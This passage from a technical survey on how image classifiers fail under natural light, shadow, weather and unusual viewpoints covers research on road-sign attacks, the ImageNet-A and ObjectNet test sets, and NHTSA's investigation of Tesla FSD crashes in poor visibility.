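A simulation of the moving sun gives some idea of how such a shadow might arise by accident. With an obstacle one metre in front of each of eight German signs, the harmful shadow lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. One sign was misread for 2 minutes and 45 seconds. A shadow that lasts three minutes is present for 0.5% of a ten-hour day, and most obstacles will never cast one of the right shape. Estimating the risk of accidents would also require measuring how often unplanned shadows cause errors.

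In the tests by Wang and colleagues, sunlight fooled the classifier on 39 of 48 photographs (81%) and the flashlight on 42. A difference of three photographs is too small to show that the flashlight works better, especially as all 48 show the same six prints. The rates were identical for three networks, although the search had used only one of them, so the patterns transferred well. However, the researchers give no error rate for the same prints without the added light. A network can misread a photograph of a print for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the 81% the light caused.

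Hsiao and colleagues tested their attack on signs in use on their campus. Before each attack, they filmed the sign for 20 seconds under the light and used the video to fit their simulator to that sign, so the four successes each followed preparation for that particular sign. Their digital tests cover many more signs. After 120 tries per image, the search fooled four classifiers on 61% to 82% of daytime images and 87% to 99% of night-time ones.

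They attribute the difference to the training data, because the German collection has few night photographs and the American one has many. This explanation fits the German classifiers, whose failure rates rose by about 30 points at night, but only one of the two American classifiers. The other's failure rate also rose, from 73.0% to 98.8%.

### Missing light in the training data

Gaps in the training photographs probably explain much of the weakness. *GLARE* (2022) collects photographs of real road signs in strong sun because earlier collections such as LISA contain no sun glare. A classifier trained on LISA may therefore receive its first image of a sign with a brightly lit patch during the attack.

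Adding the missing conditions to the training data helps, and searched examples seem to help more than random ones. Hsiao and colleagues trained classifiers on images from their own search, which cut the attack's daytime success rate from 61–82% to 12–21%. Zhong and colleagues trained with random shadows instead. The share of images on which their attack failed rose from about 2% to 41% for the American signs and from about 10% to 26% for the German ones, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.1 points. The two defences faced different attacks, but the pattern matches Engstrom and colleagues' finding that training on the worst of ten rotations helped more than training on random ones.

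The size and variety of the training data may also matter. The circle of light that fooled the sign classifiers on most images lowered the CLIP models' scores by at most three points. CLIP was trained on far more photographs than the sign classifiers, but the targets also differed, since CLIP was tested on everyday objects in COCO photographs rather than cropped road signs.

None of these light and shadow tests involved a deployed product. The road-sign experiments used classifiers that researchers had trained on public datasets, and the others used openly available models. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) fooled the sign recognition in two production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan E-Note, at least 60% of the time, but it used a reflective patch stuck to the sign.

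### Does the weather occur in the world?

Researchers often call the images from these searches natural or physically plausible. A failure counts as natural only if the weather or lighting condition occurs in the deployment domain, people agree on what the image shows, and a real camera would record much the same image.

Zhong and colleagues come closest to using measured conditions. They compared shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs and found that shaded areas kept 43% of the lightness on average, while their colour barely changed. They used the 43% figure in their main test. But they did not measure where real shadows fall on signs, and their search places the triangular shadow wherever it most misleads the model.

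*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) uses a driving simulator, where each shadow can have a cause in the scene. It varies the brightness and angle of the light to produce shadows that could confuse a system that follows lane markings. It also covers reflections of the sun, street lamps and other vehicles, including reflections on wet roads.

Fog would be easy to bound, because weather stations record visibility, which is roughly 3/β. A β of 0.03 per metre corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres. A tester could look up how often visibility falls that low on a given route and exclude any fog denser than the records show.

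Hu and colleagues' search over rain varies six raindrop parameters independently, and their ranges are not tied to measured rainfall. In a real photograph, the parameters depend on each other and on the camera. A large drop falls at about nine metres per second, so an exposure of a hundredth of a second turns it into a streak about nine centimetres long. The streak's width depends on the size of the drop, and its apparent size depends on its distance from the camera. A search that ignores these links can combine values that no real rain produces, and its goal of finding errors does not rule out such combinations.

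### Do people still recognise the content?

The penalties in these searches limit how much an image changes, but a small penalty does not prove that people would still give the image the same label. Ollikka and colleagues tested people on rotated objects, whereas Hu and colleagues rely on penalties, and Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how natural the images looked.

On the four-point scale, the original photographs averaged 3.65. Images with random lamps scored between 2.24 and 2.56, and those with searched lamps between 2.11 and 2.17. The redrawing therefore accounts for most of the drop in score, and the search for a small remainder. These scores are hard to reconcile with the description of the images as natural. They also don't show whether the label is still correct, since a strangely lit dog can be easy to recognise.

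People judged some attacks against road signs similarly. In the user study of *Trapped by Their Own Light*, ordinary signs scored 1.81 on a five-point scale of unnaturalness, while the earlier attacks in the comparison all scored at least 3.69. An odd appearance matters most for deliberate attacks, because a passer-by may notice and remove the cause. An accidental error matters as long as the conditions that cause it can occur and the correct answer remains clear.

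### Does the effect survive a real camera?

A program that brightens a finished photograph leaves out the camera's response to light. When a strong light enters the frame, most cameras shorten the exposure, which darkens everything else, and shift the colours to compensate for any tint. Watanabe and colleagues left both functions on in their robot tests, so their physical results include this response. Hu and colleagues tested rain, and Liu and colleagues tested lamps, only in digital images. The obvious next test would be to film the same scenes in dry and wet weather.

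In the digital test by Zhao and colleagues, the coloured triangle did the most damage to OpenAI CLIP, which lost 82 points, and the least to EVA-CLIP, which lost 62. When they projected the light onto real objects, the order changed. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP misread a large share of the frames, while OpenAI CLIP misread fewer and still responded to the same parts of the image as before. The physical examples are few and the camera never moved, but they don't support using a digital test to rank models by their robustness to real light.

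## Photographs that models misread

When a model fails on a render or a redrawn photograph, the software that made the picture may be part of the cause. Two test sets from 2019, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, avoid this problem by using only real photographs. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from public websites that a reference model misclassified. For ObjectNet, researchers paid people to photograph household objects in assigned positions, and kept the pictures whether or not any model recognised them.

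### ImageNet-A: keeping only the failures

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted errors that nobody could excuse. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and left out those that are easy to confuse, so a model might mistake a Persian cat for a candle but never one terrier for a nearly identical one. They then downloaded photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled, and filtered them:

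1. Classify ten crops of each photograph with two versions of ResNet-50, and discard the photograph if any crop gets the correct label.
2. Discard it as well if either network gives the correct class a score above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx.
4. From the rest, pick clear photographs by hand that show only one of the classes.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks misclassified, then limited how often the same confusion could recur, which left 1,452. They picked 80 of these. The whole dataset has 7,500 photographs.

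Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the regular ImageNet photographs of these classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2%. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining fifth below 2%. Many errors seemed to come from the background or a superficial resemblance. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, and labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff in one image, a lynx in another and a fox squirrel in a third.

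### ObjectNet: photographing under assigned conditions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) recruited 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker put an object they owned in one of four rooms, turned it to one of 50 orientations, and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45°. A box with labelled faces, drawn over the phone's camera view, showed the required pose, which workers could match to within about 20°. The instructions described most objects only in words, to avoid steering people towards a typical chair or teapot.

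Workers earned $10 an hour and spent a minute and a half on each object, so a photograph cost about 25 cents in wages. The researchers rejected 48% of the 95,824 pictures, and many of the rejected ones showed a screen instead of a real object. That left 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. ResNet-152 was right 29% of the time.

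Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the assigned conditions. For each class, they ranked the rooms, viewpoints and orientations from best to worst, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for orientations.

Ranking the conditions after seeing the results exaggerates these gaps. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. At 29% accuracy, chance alone would put the best of four equally difficult rooms about 15 points above the worst, and the gap for three viewpoints would be about 10 points. The figures are therefore no evidence that the room matters, and only weak evidence that viewpoint does. Tests on rendered images are better evidence that rotation matters, because only the object's rotation changed.

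Part of the drop on ObjectNet occurs simply because classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned mostly from pictures of single objects, whereas ObjectNet's photographs show whole scenes (Borji, *Contemplating real-world object classification*, 2021). Cropping each photograph to the object recovered 10–15% of the lost performance.

Retraining on a few ObjectNet photographs recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. The same number of photographs had added about 37 points on average on 11 other datasets. With 64 per class, accuracy on ObjectNet reached only 50%.

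### How filtering distorts the scores

Suppose two classifiers each misread 10% of a large collection, and their errors are independent. If a researcher keeps only the photographs that the first one misreads, the first will score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full collection. A score on a filtered set measures how far a model shares the errors of the reference model used to filter it, so such scores exaggerate the reference model's weakness compared with others.

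Models share many errors. The ResNet-50 that scored 2.17% was not one of the two networks used for filtering, yet it failed on nearly all the same photographs. These shared errors must come mainly from the design and the training data, since chance effects of one training run would not recur in another. The 15% rule also contributes to the overlap, because it removes near misses that a second network might get right.

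*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) showed the effect of filtering across 204 models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered datasets, including ObjectNet, the initial drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. An analysis cited in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) may explain these results. It found that a more accurate model's mistakes are typically a subset of a less accurate model's, so a model weaker than ResNet-50 repeats almost all of its errors, while a stronger one avoids many of them.

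Filtering also removes any information about how often models misread photographs. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the networks' filter, but that isn't an error rate, because it includes wrongly labelled and unrecognisable pictures and leaves out every photograph with even one correctly labelled crop. The final 80 photographs are 0.1% of the downloads, but Hendrycks and colleagues could have picked hundreds more with more time.

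The workers' photographs are a form of random testing, so ObjectNet measures an average error. But the average is over a distribution that the researchers designed, in which a chair is as likely to be upside down in a bathroom as upright in a kitchen. A household robot would see the upright chair in a kitchen far more often.

### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

Scores on both sets have risen greatly. The leading models in the table are CLIP-style and were trained on about one to ten billion captioned images. The ObjectNet column covers the 113 shared classes.

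| Model | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 6.1% | 29% |
| TuringViT-24L (2026) | 89.7% | 81.1% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt (2025) | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| PE-core G (2025) | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| People (rough estimates) | 90% | 95% |

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores, for Meta's PE-core G model. The model scores lower on ImageNet itself, at 85.4%, but that test has 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse. PE-core G's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0% when the choices were expanded to all 313 ObjectNet classes.

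*TuringViT* (2026), from the car maker Xpeng, suggests what caused some of the progress. The researchers trained a small version of the model on 25 million pictures and added one improvement at a time. Replacing web captions with better ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.6% to 57.2%, and on ObjectNet from 36.6% to 53.7%. Training on pictures of varied resolution then raised the scores to 75.0% and 62.3%. Some of that second gain may come from the extra detail in larger pictures, which would help with small objects. When the researchers trained the same small version on about 850 million pictures, a short final stage on photographs and video raised its accuracy on ObjectNet from 75.7% to 79.7%. Video often shows an object from several sides, so this last gain is consistent with Omniview-Tuning's benefit from many views of many objects.

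ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so a model trained on billions of web pictures may have learned from some of them. ObjectNet is better protected because its photographs were new, its licence forbids training on them, and each has a thin red border that helps researchers trace copies.

Even without any such overlap, PE-core G's 92.6% on ImageNet-A would not mean that natural failures have become rare. Repeating the filtering with PE-core G as the reference model would produce a set on which it scores close to zero. On ObjectNet's shared classes, which nobody selected for difficulty, it still misclassifies about one photograph in eight.

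### Label errors and human accuracy

A search for photographs that a model misreads also collects photographs with wrong labels. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a collection are mislabelled, and a model misreads 10% of the rest. Mislabelled photographs then make up about 9% of its apparent failures. If the model improves until it misreads only 1% of the rest, they make up about half. A person therefore has to check more of the filtered photographs as models improve, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues finished the selection by hand. Graduate students memorised the classes and spent several months on it.

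Ambiguous pictures and faulty labels account for many of the apparent errors that models make on ImageNet's test set. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that about 20% of the photographs have more than one valid label. For that paper, experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models. According to the summary in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), the model was right, the picture was ambiguous or the label was faulty in 298 of them (44%). *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that a SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% with the original labels and 92.9% on a cleaner version of the test set. About half of its apparent errors disappear, though the cleaning may also have removed some difficult pictures.

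The human figures in the table are less exact than the models' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Barbu and colleagues asked seven people which objects were present in ObjectNet scenes, an easier question than choosing a single label, and called the resulting 95% preliminary. The images that people consistently got wrong showed unusual specimens or views that hid the object's shape. PE-core G's 2.6-point lead on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't prove that it recognises objects better than people do. The estimates do show that people found most of the photographs easy in 2019, when the best classifiers failed on most of them.

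### An audit of vision-language models

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A and on other images chosen to mislead. One of these other sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, for example on a handwritten sticker. Another consists of generated images of animals. A genetic algorithm searched for descriptions, such as dogs stretching on a foggy day, that would lead an image generator to produce pictures that classifiers misread. Only ImageNet-A tests natural variation in real photographs, because RTA-100 involves tampering with the scene and the animal images are artificial.

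Six of the models were "robust" versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained on small pixel changes. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP2 did best on nearly every set. Jia and colleagues also tested the models on outlining objects and answering questions, and again found SigLIP2 the most robust. Programs, including GPT-4o for the questions, produced the ImageNet-A reference answers for these two tasks, so the results are less certain than the classification results.

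The audit's warning about hardened models is important, but it lacks a control for fine-tuning. Researchers usually harden CLIP by fine-tuning it on ImageNet, and fine-tuning can lower accuracy on other datasets even without any pixel attack. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6%. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the hardened model TeCoA, which gained five points on ImageNet but lost an average of 11.5 points across 14 datasets.

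Some of the hardened models' weakness on ImageNet-A may therefore come from specialising on ImageNet. Separating the two causes would require fine-tuning the same CLIP model on the same photographs with and without the pixel attack. Three gentler methods in *The Geometry of Robustness* avoided the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, keeping accuracy on ImageNet-A between 47.6% and 48.5%.

### Why pixel robustness and natural robustness come apart

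Robustness to natural variation does not protect a model against pixel attacks. The CLIP model that correctly labelled half of ImageNet-A scored 0% on the same photographs when an attacker could slightly change the pixels.

The reverse is nearly as clear. Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one, and β(acc₁) is the typical accuracy on the harder set for standard models with the same acc₁. A positive ρ means that a model does better on the harder set than its accuracy on the ordinary set would predict. Across the non-standard models in their collection, effective robustness to pixel attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected to resemble ImageNet's own as closely as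 possible. A model's resistance to pixel changes is therefore a very poor predictor of how it will cope with a different set of photographs.

One reason is that natural changes can be much larger than the changes an attacker is usually allowed to make. A typical attack on CLIP can change each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range, whereas laying a chair on its side changes most of the chair's pixels by far more. Adversarial training makes the model's answer stable in a tiny region around each training image, and a photograph of the overturned chair lies well outside that region.

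Adversarial training can also make a model depend more on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results to predict y. If an attacker can add any change δ with norm ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the largest squared error is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

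Training against the attacker therefore penalises the norm of the weights. If two features, the shape of a cow and the grass behind it, always agree in the training photographs, a model with weight 1 on shape and 0 on grass makes the same predictions there as a model with weight ½ on each. For p = 2, q is also 2, and the norm is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Splitting the weight makes the attack less effective, so training favours the second model, which relies partly on grass and loses half its evidence when the cow stands on a beach.

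With p = ∞, the attacker may change every feature by up to ε. Then q is 1 and both models have a norm of 1, so splitting the weight no longer helps. Relying on the background helps only if its feature has a larger scale than the shape feature, because it then needs a smaller weight for the same effect.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on twenty adversarially trained classifiers, using ObjectNet and four other image sets. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger with p = 2 training than with p = ∞. Hardened versions of CLIP are mostly trained with p = ∞, so the theory may explain only part of the audit's result.

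The conflict doesn't appear on every dataset. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had a positive ρ on neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly, with an average of 6.7 points on one of two video sets. But these models were less accurate to begin with, and on that set the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored 8.5 points lower than the originals on the worst frames. On ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings and sculptures, one adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training.

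### Photographs compared with renderings

A misread photograph shows that the failure can happen with a real object, light and camera. Tests on photographs can also correct overly optimistic results from simulations. For example, VIAT's gain of 50.6 points on rendered views shrank to 1.5 on ObjectNet. Photographs also contain things that nobody thought to make a simulation parameter, such as clutter, an unusual teapot design or a hand holding the object.

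Renderings are much better than photographs for finding the cause of a failure. ImageNet-A doesn't record camera angle or lighting, and it has no second picture of the same object that the model classifies correctly. ObjectNet records the assigned room, orientation and viewpoint, but different workers photographed different objects, so comparing chairs in two orientations also means comparing two sets of chairs.

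Researchers can also use a renderer to search for images that each new model misreads, whereas a fixed set of photographs goes out of date. PE-core G misreads only about 555 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs, and some of those may have wrong labels. Building a replacement set would mean filtering a new collection of photographs and checking it by hand.

The range of objects is also limited, because ObjectNet's workers could only photograph things they could safely pick up and turn around at home. This rules out the lorries, road signs and pedestrians that a self-driving car has to recognise.

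## Crash records from cars that rely on cameras

Crash records cover road scenes, which ObjectNet leaves out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance under its Standing General Order. The agency's most relevant investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone, so it has no other type of sensor to use when sun, fog or dust degrades the image.

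### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one crash the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y hit the pedestrian, and the other three cars were Model 3s.

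On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and lists six more recent incidents for the agency to examine. The investigation had grown to cover an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, partly because it now included newer models.

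In 2024 NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was describing the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the system was impaired and to warn the driver.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests and a deadline of 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

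### How a car notices that its cameras are impaired

An object detector returns the same empty list of boxes whether the road is clear or fog hides a lorry, so the car needs a second signal to tell the two situations apart. Tesla calls its version the degradation detection system, and introduced it by software update when it moved to cameras alone. The system checks whether conditions have impaired the cameras, and should alert the driver if they have. It can also make errors, so the same fog may cause both it and the detector to fail.

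NHTSA counts only conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. It leaves out ordinary rain, darkness and some bright lights, which the car can handle with wipers, headlights and a change of exposure. For the rest, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on, how long after detection it issues an alert, and how long after the alert FSD hands over control.

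A simple calculation explains why the timing matters so much. A car needs a distance d to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, and a lorry is standing in its lane. With firm braking of 7 m/s², an attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 45 + 64 = 109 metres to stop. A driver who is looking elsewhere and takes five seconds to react needs 214 metres. An alert that comes when the lorry appears is too late for either of them. A warning about the fog can still help, because the fog is visible sooner. To stop within 100 metres, the attentive driver would have to slow to about 102 km/h and the distracted one to about 58 km/h.

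Early warnings can bring many false alarms. Suppose the cameras are impaired for one minute in every thousand, and the system catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. The driver gets about ten false alarms for every correct one and may learn to ignore the warnings. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays or suppresses some real ones.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the decision threshold, the counts of correct and incorrect decisions, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, for both the older detection software and a newer component called Vision Failsafe Ranker. It has also asked how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so made the system miss more real problems. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and has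 requested any study of how the change affected drivers.

### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the impact, or both. Tesla's answers also included other crashes in similar surroundings, where the driver got no alert or got one too late to react. NHTSA writes that in each of these additional crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". That finding may not apply to all nine crashes, since the one that killed the pedestrian, for example, was a different kind of collision.

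Given the laboratory searches over weather and light, one would expect FSD to lose track of a lead vehicle. But the public summaries don't give the density of the fog, the height of the sun or the distance at which FSD lost the vehicle. Without those parameters, a tester can't reproduce the crashes in a simulator or check whether a slightly different condition would have been harmless.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, because an alert two seconds earlier would affect a crash even if the driver still hit the vehicle ahead.

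Three out of nine is also a very imprecise estimate. If the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. But they are not a random sample, and Tesla assessed its own update. The figure is most informative about the other six crashes, because Tesla had an incentive to find a benefit in those too.

NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system, but the agency said in March that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so the evidence against the original system is much stronger.

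In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a further improvement, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA cites the call in its closing summary of the first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Readings taken straight from the sensor could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but they could not recover detail in pixels that the sun has already driven to their maximum value. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

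### Tesla's case for cameras and supervision

FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports that, in a separate investigation of traffic violations, Tesla argued that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This is a fair description of a system that Tesla sells as "Supervised", but the argument is less convincing when the driver has no sign that the system is failing. A driver can see fog through the windscreen but not whether the software is working properly in it, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired.

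Tesla's publicity also weakens this defence. NHTSA's July letter lists 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". The agency asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

The second argument is that radar would make the car less safe. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also said that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network. In messages to Electrek, Musk accepted that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, which Electrek's editor disputes.

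The argument about noise is coherent because it concerns average safety, while the crashes reflect the worst conditions. Suppose conditions that blind the cameras make up one mile in a thousand, and radar would prevent ten crashes in every million of those miles. Radar would then prevent one crash per hundred million miles of all driving. If false radar signals caused more than about one extra crash per hundred million clear miles, removing the radar would make the car safer overall but more dangerous in fog. Determining whether this is true of real cars would take crash or error rates with and without radar in both kinds of conditions.

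In the earlier phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal paper, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The paper's contents are not public, and Electrek infers from the title alone that it contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss.

### The white lorry of 2016

The best-known crash of this kind happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across its path, killing the car's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Many accounts of adversarial examples have repeated that explanation.

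The official investigation attributes less of the crash to perception, and does so less certainly. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2017) found that the car's systems did not identify the lorry, gave no warning and did not brake, and that they were not designed to identify traffic crossing the car's path. Emergency braking at the time dealt mainly with vehicles ahead in the same lane, which a camera sees from behind. A trailer seen from the side was outside the system's deployment domain whatever its colour, so the crash doesn't show that the system would have detected a dark trailer.

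The car also had radar, which a bright sky does not affect, so the white paint cannot be the whole explanation. Adding a second sensor does not help if the software is not built to act on its data. The sun was not shining into the camera either, because the car was heading east in the late afternoon.

The Board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods. NHTSA, which closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, calculated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 miles an hour, the car would travel about 230 metres in that time, enough for an attentive driver to stop.

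### Simulating rare conditions

Waiting for crashes is a slow and dangerous way to learn where a system fails, so developers also simulate rare conditions. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes the newest simulator from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and its traffic, or send the simulated car along a different path from the one a real car recorded. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant.

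Such a simulator can supply scenes that a fleet might never record, and it can show the same junction in clear air and in fog, which no crash record does. It shares a weakness with the relighting attacks, where the image generator seemed to cause some of the errors. A model trained on video learns what glare usually looks like in a finished picture, but it may not reproduce how a particular sensor responds when the sun saturates part of it. The Tesla investigation is largely about that response.

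Waymo publishes examples of scenes, but not how many failures they exposed or what share of those failures recurred on the road. Sorokin and Friedl carried out a small version of the check that is needed when they reconstructed 53 rendered cabins in a real car. For fog, developers can at least base the simulated conditions on measurements. Waymo has described using its cars in San Francisco as moving weather stations that estimate visibility, and developers could use such data to decide what range of fog densities to search and how much weight to give each one.

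### What the crash count leaves out

Like the photographs in ImageNet-A, the nine crashes include only failures. If the degradation detection system warned a driver in time and the driver braked, no crash occurred and NHTSA received no report. The late warnings in these crashes therefore do not show whether the system usually warns in time or hardly ever does.

To tell these apart, NHTSA would need the number of uneventful miles in the same conditions. In its July letter, it asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by driving mode, including FSD and manual driving. Those figures would give a better denominator than the number of cars, but they wouldn't separate fog from clear air. In one statement included in the letter, Tesla claims that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. That total covers all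 driving modes and all weather, so it can't be used to calculate the risk of FSD in glare.

Even a crash rate for FSD in fog would need to be compared with the rate for human driving, and drivers can skew that comparison by choosing when to switch the system on. If they take over in the thickest fog, FSD will look safer than it is. If they use it mostly on fast roads, its crashes may look more severe than those of human drivers in town. Comparing the same cars on the same roads in similar visibility, with and without FSD, would remove some of these differences. NHTSA's public documents contain no such comparison.

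Some crashes are probably missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit of late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

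Other reports may describe failures that were not the car's. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration because the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. Many complaints alone do not establish a defect. The visibility case is stronger because NHTSA has reviewed how the system behaved in individual crashes.

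Outsiders can check very little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that hostile people could use them to smear the brand. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). One set of answers has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

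A federal judge has upheld part of this secrecy, ruling that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that disclosing data on the operational design domain, the industry's term for the deployment domain, would do harm. The narratives are probably the greater loss for research on natural failures, because they could describe what was in front of the car.

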